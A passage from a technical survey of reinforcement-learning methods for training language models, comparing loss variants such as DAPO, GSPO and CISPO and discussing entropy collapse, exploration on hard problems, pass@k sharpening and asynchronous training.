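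Experiments haven't settled the question. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) tried two kinds of averaging at two learning rates.

| Model | Learning rate | By response | By token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 20.2% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 24.4% | 21.5% |

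Averaging by response did better in three of the four comparisons, although it is the version with the known bias. In *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026), averaging by token did only slightly better than two alternatives, with an average of 32.2% against 31.8% and 31.3%.

### DAPO's four changes

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to reproduce DeepSeek's results with open code and data. Their first run of GRPO on the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B scored 30 on AIME 2024, whereas DeepSeek had reached 47 with the same model. They made four changes to GRPO. One was to average the loss by token, and the others concern clipping, groups whose responses all score the same, and responses cut off at the length limit.

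PPO's usual clip holds back rare tokens far more than likely ones. When Yu and colleagues trained with it, the policy's choices became nearly deterministic early in training, a problem called entropy collapse, and some groups came to hold almost identical responses. They raised the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 but kept the lower limit at 0.8, because reducing it could push the probabilities of rare tokens toward zero.

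The new limit makes only a small difference in any single update, letting a token with a probability of 0.01 reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* found that a higher limit helped models that had already been fine-tuned but did little for pretrained models, and sometimes hurt them. The clip affected only about 0.3% of the pretrained models' tokens. DAPO also used a pretrained model, so the type of model can't fully explain when a higher limit helps. The number of updates per batch may matter too, since DAPO made 16.

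A group whose responses all get the same score provides no training signal, and such groups become more common as the policy improves. If half the prompts in a batch of 512 produce such groups, only 256 prompts contribute to the update, which makes it noisier. DAPO's *dynamic sampling* discards these groups and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full. This requires more responses per update, but DAPO needed fewer updates, and total training time hardly changed. The share of prompts whose responses all get a perfect score shows how much of a batch is wasted.

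Dynamic sampling doesn't make hard prompts more useful. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that when every prompt gets the same number of responses, the hardest prompts are nearly always discarded, and training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. It instead varies the number of responses by prompt.

DAPO's last change concerns responses that reach the length limit before giving an answer. These normally count as failures, even if the reasoning was sound. Excluding them from the loss made training more stable. Yu and colleagues then added a gradual penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1.

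The table shows the AIME 2024 score after each addition, averaged over 32 attempts at the exam.

| Method | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | |
| + ignoring cut-off responses | 36 | 6 |
| + higher upper clip limit | 38 | 2 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 | 3 |
| + averaging by token | 42 | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | 8 |

The full method beat DeepSeek's score of 47 with half as many updates. The gain from each change is less certain because it depends on the changes already in place; dynamic sampling, for example, might have added less if it had come first. Averaging over 32 attempts at the exam reduces the effect of luck in answering, but doesn't account for differences between training runs. Token averaging added only one point, but Yu and colleagues kept it because it made training steadier and helped response length grow more healthily.

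### One ratio for the whole response

In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the Qwen team at Alibaba reports a more serious problem with very large models: GRPO runs could collapse and fail to recover, even when restarted from an earlier checkpoint with new settings. The team attributes this to the token ratios. A ratio corrects for a change of policy only on average over many samples, but GRPO has just one sampled token at each position. The ratios also apply to individual tokens, while the reward is given for the whole response.

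Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) therefore gives a response of $T$ tokens a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/T} = \exp\left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \rho_t \right)$$

If each of a response's 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the whole response has become $1.001^{1000} \approx 2.72$ times as likely, but the geometric mean of the ratios is still 1.001. Taking the mean keeps the ratios of short and long responses on a similar scale, so one clipping range works for both. That range has to be tiny, and Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 to 1.0004. With that range, a response with a ratio of 1.001 and a positive advantage would lose its whole gradient, while PPO's usual clipping range wouldn't clip any of its tokens.

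GSPO was designed for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a single update changed about 10% of the experts that the model used for the same response. These switches can change token ratios sharply for reasons unrelated to the advantages. Many of these changes cancel when averaged over a long response, as ratios of 2 and 0.5 do. Before GSPO, the Qwen team recorded which experts each token used and forced the updated model to use them again. GSPO removed the need for this *routing replay*, which GRPO required to train properly and which used extra memory and communication.

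Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on that model, using routing replay and a carefully tuned clipping range for GRPO. GSPO reached higher training reward and better benchmark scores with the same amount of computation, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. A clipped fraction that would be alarming in a PPO run is therefore normal for GSPO.

GSPO's explanation is less well supported than its results. The correct weight for the example response is 2.72, so the geometric mean isn't a proper correction either. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B using GSPO's clip, with and without its weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped, so the benefit probably comes from clipping whole responses. GSPO also doesn't fix other faults, since it still divides by the group's standard deviation and by the length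 of each response.

### Keeping the gradient of clipped tokens

MiniMax traced its trouble with GRPO to the clipping of the probability ratio. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a model with 456 billion parameters that failed to develop long reasoning during early tests. Words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which often begin a change of direction, were rare in the model's output. One update was enough to push their ratios past the upper limit, so they contributed nothing to the rest of the 16 rounds of updates on each batch. Raising the limit, as DAPO does, did not solve the problem.

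MiniMax's method, CISPO, caps the ratio but keeps the gradient:

$$L^{\text{CISPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t \text{sg}\big( \min(\rho_t, c) \big)\, A_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

Here $c$ is the cap, and sg means the optimiser treats the capped ratio as a constant. This is REINFORCE with a limited correction for older samples. The table compares the multiplier on $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ for PPO with a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 and for CISPO with a cap of 5.

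| Advantage | Ratio | PPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Lambert describes the cap as accepting some bias in exchange for less noise. CISPO also gives up PPO's main safeguard, because it keeps pushing a token's probability in the same direction even after that probability has changed a lot. When the probability is falling, the push shrinks along with the ratio, but Qi and colleagues' runs without any mask, described earlier, suggest that this may not always prevent a collapse.

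In MiniMax's test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many training steps. In a run that uses PPO's clip, listing the clipped tokens with their original probabilities can show whether the clip is too tight. It probably is if many of them are rare words that start a new line of reasoning.

### Which changes matter in combination

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared these choices in a single set-up, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, measured its success rate on 1,000 held-out problems, and fitted a curve to the success rate $R$ after an amount of computation $C$:

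$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the gain from $R_0$ to $A$, and a larger $B$ makes the rise steeper. With $B = 1.92$, a run achieves 93% of its gain after $4C_{\text{mid}}$ of computation. The curve separates a method's learning speed from the success rate it eventually approaches.

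Khatri and colleagues first changed one part of a GRPO-like baseline at a time.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | GSPO and CISPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO; CISPO was slightly ahead late in training |
| 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer | ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Averaging | over all tokens of a prompt's responses had the highest ceiling |
| Standard deviation of the group, of the batch, or none | about equal |
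| Dropping groups with equal scores | higher ceiling |
| Dropping prompts for good after 90% success | higher ceiling |

They combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reverted one part at a time to the baseline's version and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. Now almost none of the reversions changed the ceiling by more than 0.02, which was also the spread between three identical runs. Going back to DAPO's loss mainly slowed learning, lowering $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77.

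This is probably because several changes fix the same weakness. Using 32-bit numbers reduces the difference between the probabilities that the generation and training software compute. DAPO's loss is very sensitive to errors in the ratios, so it can nearly catch up once they are accurate. A change that improves plain GRPO may therefore not improve a better recipe.

Robustness is a stronger reason to choose CISPO. DAPO's performance ceiling depended on the exact upper clip limit, while CISPO did about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO was also insensitive to its clipping range once the range had the right order of magnitude, but the range from the original GSPO paper worked poorly. Several GSPO runs diverged partway through. Restarting from a checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for a larger mixture-of-experts model.

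Other settings mattered more than the choice of loss. These are the ceilings for ScaleRL with one setting changed.

| Setting | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, batch of 768 responses | 0.610 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 |
| 8, 24 or 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, same batch | 0.585 to 0.595 |

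The larger batch and the longer responses both slowed learning at first, so anyone relying on a short test would have rejected them. Khatri and colleagues also recommend watching the share of responses cut off at the length limit. In runs with a batch size of 768, training usually broke down when that share reached 10–15%. With ScaleRL, the share stayed below 5% for most of training.

The ceilings are estimates from fitted curves. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the same formula and found that, in mathematics, its predictions were reliable up to about twice the computation used for fitting. They were less reliable for coding and planning. The paper also notes that most runs stop long before they level off, so their ceilings are hard to estimate.

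### Gains no larger than the noise

The ranking of the losses may not hold for other tasks either. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended requests. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, DAPO scored 45.2, GSPO 44.3 and CISPO 42.4, and the order was the same on a second benchmark. Khatri and colleagues' first comparison found the reverse order.

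Differences of a point or two between GRPO and Dr. GRPO can come from the random seed. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which changes the normalisation, by training a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% in one run, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two. The gap between the two Dr. GRPO runs was 1.5 points, nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between the better one and GRPO. The growth in response length that Dr. GRPO is meant to prevent could also easily fail to appear in such short runs.

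A gain can also be limited to one test. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compared Dr. GRPO with a variant called Sign, using eight responses per prompt. Seven Dr. GRPO runs scored between 80.9% and 82.2% on GSM8K, while individual Sign runs reached 84% and 93.6%. On the harder MATH-500, the same Sign models averaged 29.3%, below the Dr. GRPO models' 32.3%.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) presents Cue-GRPO, a variant of GRPO that gives more credit to unusual correct solutions. The table shows results on AIME problems from repeated runs with three seeds, measured by success in one attempt (pass@1) and in any of 256 attempts (pass@256).

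| Seed | GRPO, pass@1 | Cue-GRPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@256 | Cue-GRPO, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 8.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| 42 | 7.6% | 8.6% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| 123 | 8.7% | 8.2% | 44.4% | 46.7% |

Cue-GRPO is ahead at 256 attempts with all three seeds. At one attempt, it is ahead with seed 42 but behind with the other two.

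## Keeping the model exploring

*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) points out that a policy can learn only from responses it has sampled. A critic or a group average can help evaluate those responses, but neither produces better ones. Training therefore has to balance repeating what has worked (exploitation), which the policy gradient favors, with trying alternatives that might work better (exploration).

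Suppose a policy solves a problem by method A with probability 0.5 and by method B with probability 0.2, and otherwise fails. Both methods earn a reward of 1, so with a baseline of 0.7 both have an advantage of 0.3. But the policy samples A more often, so A is reinforced more often. After one average update with a step size of 1, the probabilities are 0.56 for A, 0.205 for B and 0.235 for failure. A is now 2.7 times as likely as B, up from 2.5 times, although the two methods are equally good.

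### Exploring from a pretrained model

A random policy can explore an Atari game because the controller has at most 18 actions and random presses will sometimes score a point. A language model that picked at random from 100,000 tokens would write a given ten-token sentence once in $10^{50}$ attempts. Pretraining makes exploration possible by concentrating probability on sensible text, but it also limits what the policy can find. A method that the pretrained model would use once in a million responses will almost never appear during training. Developers now add worked reasoning to the data before reinforcement learning begins, a step Lambert calls crucial to scaling reinforcement learning well.

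Robots controlled by pretrained models have a similar limitation. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) trained robot policies that follow written instructions. Adding random noise to the actions and a bonus for varied behaviour helped on hard tasks, but varying the wording of the instruction helped more. Even before training, better wording raised the success rate on hard tasks from 1.3% to 6.4%. For a single task with those success rates, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would rise from 10% to 41%.

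### Entropy and why it collapses

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choice of the next token is:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v)$$

If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. It falls to 0.33 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.06 for 0.99 and 0.01. Training logs usually show the average entropy over all tokens in a batch. In an entropy collapse, like the one Yu and colleagues saw with PPO's usual clip, this average falls close to zero early in training.

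Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out what drives the fall in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. A language model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities. If an update changes the raw scores by small amounts $\Delta z(v)$, each probability changes by $\pi(v)$ times the difference between $\Delta z(v)$ and its average. Substituting this into the formula for entropy gives

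$$\Delta H \approx -\text{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big( \log \pi(v),\, \Delta z(v) \big)$$

When the update mostly raises the raw scores of tokens that are already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In a simplified update, each raw score moves by a step size $\eta$ times the token's advantage $A(v)$, so entropy changes by $\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \text{Cov}(\log \pi, A)$. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) applies the same rule to complete answers.

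If exactly one option is correct and has probability $p$, its advantage is $1-p$ and every other option's is $-p$. The covariance is then $p(\log p + H)$. Entropy falls if $p$ is greater than $e^{-H}$ and rises if it is smaller. Here are the results for three options with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, where $H = 0.80$ and $e^{-H} = 0.45$.

| Correct option | Change in entropy |
|---|---|
| the one with probability 0.7 | $-0.31\eta$ |
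| the one with probability 0.2 | $+0.16\eta$ |
| the one with probability 0.1 | $+0.15\eta$ |

Entropy falls when training reinforces answers the policy already favoured, and rises when training corrects the policy. Reinforcement of favoured answers is much more common. Fan tested five models on 300 mathematics problems. Among the problems with both correct and wrong samples, the correct answer was in the minority on only 4% to 22%, depending on the model.

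Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to the accuracy $R$ and the entropy $H$ of runs that took no measures to preserve entropy:

$$R = b - a\, e^{H}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. With invented values of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, accuracy is 26% at an entropy of 1, 47% at 0.5 and 60% at zero. The 60% is the ceiling, $b - a$, because entropy can't fall below zero. The covariance explains why entropy usually falls as the reward rises, but the exponential form is only a fit to the data. The fit also doesn't show that a run with higher entropy would reach a higher ceiling, since entropy can also come from variety that doesn't improve accuracy.

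### Remedies for collapse

The oldest remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds $c H$ to the objective, where $H$ is the policy's entropy and $c$ is a small coefficient. But the bonus rewards any spread of probability, even onto bad tokens. If a policy that is certain of one token moves 1% of its probability to 100,000 nonsense tokens, its entropy rises by 0.17, about a quarter of the gain from splitting its probability evenly between two good tokens. If it did this at every position, almost every 1,000-token response would contain nonsense.

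Fan tested a bonus with $c = 0.05$ in simulations where a small model chose among five candidate answers. When the model could learn features that distinguished the problems, but only slowly, the bonus raised GRPO's pass@16 (the chance that at least one of 16 samples is correct) from 86.6% to 90.8%. The bonus made almost no difference when nothing distinguished the problems. Fan didn't tune the coefficient, so a different value might have done better.

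Raising the sampling temperature $T$ makes the responses more varied without changing the objective. Sampling at temperature $T$ replaces each token's probability with one proportional to $\pi(v)^{1/T}$. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, these become 0.81 and 0.19 at $T = 1.5$, and 0.975 and 0.025 at $T = 0.6$. A higher temperature also makes bad tokens more common. Before training, Fan's 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 51.5% of the problems in MATH-500 at $T = 0.6$ but only 38.8% at $T = 1$. The probability ratios also have to use the temperature that generated the responses, or they will compare distributions at different temperatures.

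Other remedies, such as DAPO's higher upper clip limit, act only on selected tokens. Cui and colleagues restrain the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance, either by removing their gradients or by applying a KL penalty to them alone. This targets the cause of the fall in entropy more directly than an entropy bonus does. Jiang and colleagues describe a method that trains only by penalising wrong answers. It moves probability to other plausible answers and often performs as well as ordinary training.

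Entropy can also get too high. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) trained an Nvidia model to write olympiad proofs. When entropy exceeded 0.4, the developers stopped reinforcing low-probability tokens in successful proofs. This fits the covariance rule, under which reinforcing such tokens raises entropy.

Fan's results don't support training only on high-entropy tokens, an approach that assumes these tokens are where the policy makes its important choices. Entropy, simple text features and probes of the network's internal state identified the key steps of a solution little better than chance. A method that updated only high-entropy ("forking") tokens reached 59.0% on MATH-500, compared with 64.1% for GRPO, though the two were about equal in another test of 25 updates.

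### Problems the model almost never solves

More entropy helps little if correct responses are extremely rare. The chance of finding a success depends on the total number of samples. At a success rate of 1%, going from 8 responses per group to 64 cuts the share of all-wrong groups from 92% to 53%, but eight separate groups of 8 have the same 47% chance of containing a success as one group of 64. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 299 responses at a success rate of 1%, and 2,995 at 0.1%. A critic doesn't solve this problem, because if it correctly predicts 0.01, each failure has an advantage of −0.01, which gives almost no indication of what would have worked.

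Responses may simply be hitting the length limit, which is worth checking first. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) raised gpt-oss-120b's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and the share of hard problems fell from 33.1% to 10.6%.

Hints are another option. Suppose the policy answers $K$ times without a hint and, if all those answers fail, $K_g$ times with one. If its success rates are $p$ without the hint and $s$ with it, the chance of finding a success is

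$$1 - (1-p)^K (1-s)^{K_g}$$

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this beats the same number of ordinary samples whenever $s$ is greater than $p$. With $p = 0.01$ and $s = 0.1$, four attempts of each kind produce at least one success 37% of the time, compared with 8% for eight ordinary attempts. The method gives less help as the model improves, because the model will eventually have to work without it. The level of help tends to settle where half the groups contain no successful response, which for groups of eight means a success rate of about 8% per response.

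The model can write its own hints. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained three models this way and beat GRPO by an average of 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points on six benchmarks. Hints from a stronger model raised the largest gain to 3.4 points. *Reinforcement Learning With Hints* describes Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), which starts the model partway through a known solution and trains it to finish. POPE requires a written solution to every hard problem, which can be expensive.

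A developer can also put a teacher's correct answer into the group. In *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced one response with a teacher's answer when all eight had failed. They phased this out during training, because the teacher's answers don't come from the policy and continuing to use them can make training collapse. With a 3-billion-parameter model, three existing methods that used teacher answers throughout training averaged between 24.9% and 26.2% on six mathematics benchmarks, close to GRPO's 25.7% with no teacher. Adding the phase-out schedule raised their averages to between 27.0% and 28.9%.

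Another approach is to rewrite the questions. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) collected problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts and on which GRPO made little or no progress. Putting them in easier formats, such as multiple choice, raised accuracy, and training on correct answers to the rewritten versions also improved the model on the originals. The risk is that a blind guess on a four-option question earns a reward one time in four.

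*The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) instead changes the strategy the model uses. A model tends to use one strategy for each problem, although it can follow others when told to. When every answer in a group was wrong, telling the model to use another strategy produced correct answers much more often than sampling again as usual.

#### Learning from easier problems

When a model never solves a task, the simplest solution may be to train it on easier problems too. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studied a task that the model could not solve at first. Partial rewards and incentives for variety both failed, but after easier versions of the task were added to the training set, the model eventually learned to solve the hard ones.

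Training on easier problems helps the model solve harder ones because all problems share the same weights. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) found that a prompt's success rate changes mostly through training on other prompts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the success rate rose from 44% to 77%, and the model improved as much on tasks it had never trained on as on those it had. This may partly explain why a hard prompt can go unsolved for many updates and then suddenly become solvable, a pattern that *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes.

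Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that many hard problems stayed unsolved even when the policy sampled correct responses to them. The gradients from these problems had little in common with those from other examples, so progress on other examples didn't carry over. The researchers attribute the failure to how the model represents these problems, and better sampling and optimisation didn't fix it.

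### Does training add abilities or sharpen old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The usual test compares pass@1 with pass@k for a large $k$. For a problem with success rate $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 60% to 95% and lowers it on another from 5% to 0.5%. Average pass@1 rises from 33% to 48%, but average pass@64 falls from 98% to 64%.

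In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models trained with verifiable rewards to their base models, from before reinforcement learning, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models did better when both had enough attempts. This suggests that training moves probability toward solutions the base model already had and loses some rarer ones.

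*What Broke & Why* repeated the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter model on 30 problems. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. That fall is a difference of one problem, 19 solved instead of 20, though the paper calls the result decisive. Lucky guesses also raise pass@$k$ more when $k$ is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts.

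#### Four kinds of error

Fan's analysis is more informative than a single pass@k curve because it divides a model's errors at $T = 1$ into four parts, according to what would remove them. Fan trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 150 updates, using 8 samples per problem, and measured the errors on MATH-500 with 16 samples per problem.

| What would remove the error | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
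|---|---|---|
| Lowering the temperature to 0.6 | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Taking the most common of 16 answers | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Picking out a correct answer that is in the minority | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| Nothing, because all 16 answers are wrong | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Total | 61.2% | 48.6% |

All of the improvement is in the first two rows, where a more concentrated distribution is enough to produce it. The trained model scored 51.4% at $T = 1$, and the untrained one scored 51.5% at $T = 0.6$. Measuring the untrained model at a lower temperature is therefore a way to check how much a training run has added, and it takes little compute. On a harder set of competition problems, pass@16 fell from 56.7% to 53.7%.

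The increase in the third row is only about six problems out of 500, so it's weak evidence that training suppresses correct minority answers. And 150 updates may be too few for new abilities to develop.

Fan also shows why maximising pass@1 favours concentration. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that the policy gives answer $a$, and $a^*$ the correct answer. The Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is, equals $2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2$. Rearranging gives

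$$q(a^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \text{Brier} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a q(a)^2$$

The last sum is the probability that two samples give the same answer, right or wrong. Suppose 70% of the problems in a class have answer A and 30% have answer B, and the model can't distinguish between them. Always answering A gives a pass@1 of 70%, while answering A and B in those proportions gives only 58%. But pass@16 is 70% for the first policy and 99.9% for the second. The second policy also keeps sampling B, so it can learn when B is correct if it later becomes able to distinguish the problems.

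Fan's method, Proper Scoring Policy Optimization (PSPO), removes the last term for the first 80% of training by subtracting from each answer's reward the share of other responses that gave the same answer. It then gradually restores the term. Even a group with no correct answers provides some signal, because the most common wrong answer gets the largest penalty. In the simulation with slowly learned features, PSPO raised pass@16 from GRPO's 86.6% to 95.8%, and accuracy at $T = 0.6$ from 78.1% to 78.8%. Fan hasn't yet tested it on a language model.

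#### Evidence for new abilities

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that most runs stop too early. They trained for much longer on a wide range of tasks, and reported that the model found strategies its base model couldn't reach even with extensive sampling. NVIDIA's follow-up, *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, reports continued gains in both pass@1 and pass@k over more than 3,000 updates on 1.5-billion-parameter models in five domains. The recipe also periodically resets the reference model and uses DAPO's higher clip limit and prompt filtering, so the gains can't be attributed to longer training alone.

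Experiments with agents provide similar evidence. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching documents. On one benchmark, the best score among $k$ attempts rose with each round of training at every $k$ tested. Most studies that found only sharpening used tasks the model answers in a single turn. An agent has to make many correct choices in a row, so it may almost never complete a strategy even if each step is fairly likely. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time.

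The training objective also affects exploration. Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL) approximately maximises the logarithm of each prompt's success rate, which gives hard prompts more weight. With 64 responses per prompt, its gradient weights are about 47 for a success rate of 1%, 2 for 50% and 1 for 99%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so its weights in large groups are 10, 2 and 10. *Don't Let Gains FADE* measured how steeply pass@k rises with $k$ and found that GRPO reduced the slope from 0.39 to 0.34, whereas MaxRL reduced it only to 0.37.

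*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that MaxRL usually raised pass@k above the base model's even for very large $k$, especially when training didn't go on too long. The MaxRL model was the only one to solve three of the AIME 2025 problems, and its 15 correct solutions to them were very improbable, but not impossible, under both the base model and a GRPO-trained one. Three problems is a small sample, though.

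Choosing problems because one model solved them also exaggerates that model's lead. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) picked eight problems that one method had solved and two others had not. That method's success rate on them was 9.4% in the samples used for the selection, but 3.6% in a run of 256 samples per problem.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, shows that whether RL seems to have taught a model new abilities depends on the number of attempts. With up to 128 attempts on each of 398 prompts, the trained model succeeded on 20 prompts that the base model failed, and the base model succeeded on 3 to 5 that the trained model failed, depending on how strictly people judged the images. With 1,024 attempts, the base model succeeded on 10 of those 20 prompts.

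Sharpening doesn't explain all the gains. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) compared training that only concentrates a model's existing distribution with training on a task reward. In three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, sharpening brought limited gains on mathematics and could be unstable, while the task reward could bring much larger gains. Short GRPO runs on single-turn problems seem to produce mostly sharpening, but that appears to result from the objective, the data and the length of training rather than from a limit of reinforcement learning itself.

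### Loss of variety after preference training

Variety also matters when a prompt has many good answers, such as a request for a poem or a list of names. Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that models trained with RLHF performed better on unfamiliar inputs than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but gave much more similar responses to the same prompt.

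The objective itself can make the model's outputs less varied. Suppose 55% of labellers prefer poem A to poem B, and the reference model writes both equally often. A Bradley-Terry reward model that matches these preferences scores A higher than B by $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$. The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.20/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Share of A | Share of B |
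|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% |

When the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1, the policy reproduces the labellers' split. A weaker penalty turns a slight majority preference into an almost fixed choice, even when the reward model is accurate and the optimiser works perfectly.

The comparisons may add to the problem. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) argues that labellers tend to prefer familiar text, so reward models learn to favour typical answers even when other answers are just as good. Its remedy, which needs no training, is to ask the model for several responses with their probabilities instead of a single response. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, which suggests that preference training hides much of a model's variety without erasing it.

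Average token entropy is a poor measure of this loss, because a model can vary its wording while repeating the same idea. A more direct check is to sample 20 or so responses to a fixed set of open-ended prompts, before and after training, and count the distinct ideas. For problems with a single correct answer, the equivalent check is to count the distinct final answers in each group. A fall in that number is harmless if the remaining answer is correct, but a warning sign if groups converge on a wrong one.

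## Training on samples from older weights

In the simplest training loop, generation and training alternate. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* explains that the trainer can't start computing gradients until every response in the batch has finished. Responses vary widely in length, and agent runs can take anywhere from minutes to days. If 255 of 256 responses finish within five minutes and the last one takes thirty, most of the hardware sits idle for 25 minutes.

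In asynchronous training, some processors generate responses continuously while others update the weights and periodically send them the new version. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard for most large runs and puts the speed-up at two to three times. The drawback is that responses become stale, because the weights have been updated one or more times before the trainer uses them. A long response may contain tokens from several versions of the model.

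### Staleness and engine mismatch

A second gap exists even when generation and training take turns. Generation software writes one token at a time, while training software processes whole texts in parallel, and each has its own code for the same calculations. The two add numbers in different orders, so they round differently. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, give an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 2 is 2.015625. Adding 0.0078125 to 2 gives 2 after rounding, no matter how many times you repeat it. But adding 0.0078125 to itself first, and then adding 2, gives 2.015625.

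Differences like this give the same token slightly different probabilities under the same weights. The mismatch grows when developers generate samples with 8-bit numbers to save time. It is also larger in mixture-of-experts models, where a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert.

Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, separate the two gaps. Let $\mu_{\text{old}}$ be a token's probability according to the generation software, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ its probability under the same weights according to the training software, and $\pi_\theta$ its probability under the current weights. Then

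$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{engine mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

Suppose the generation software gave a token a probability of 0.50, the training software computes 0.48 for the same weights, and later updates have raised that to 0.54. The ratio of the current probability to the one used for sampling is $0.96 \times 1.125 = 1.08$, where the first factor comes from the software mismatch and the second from the updates. If developers make only one update per fresh batch, the second factor is 1 and the method is nominally on-policy. The first factor is still 0.96, so the responses come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained.

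### Why exact correction fails on long responses

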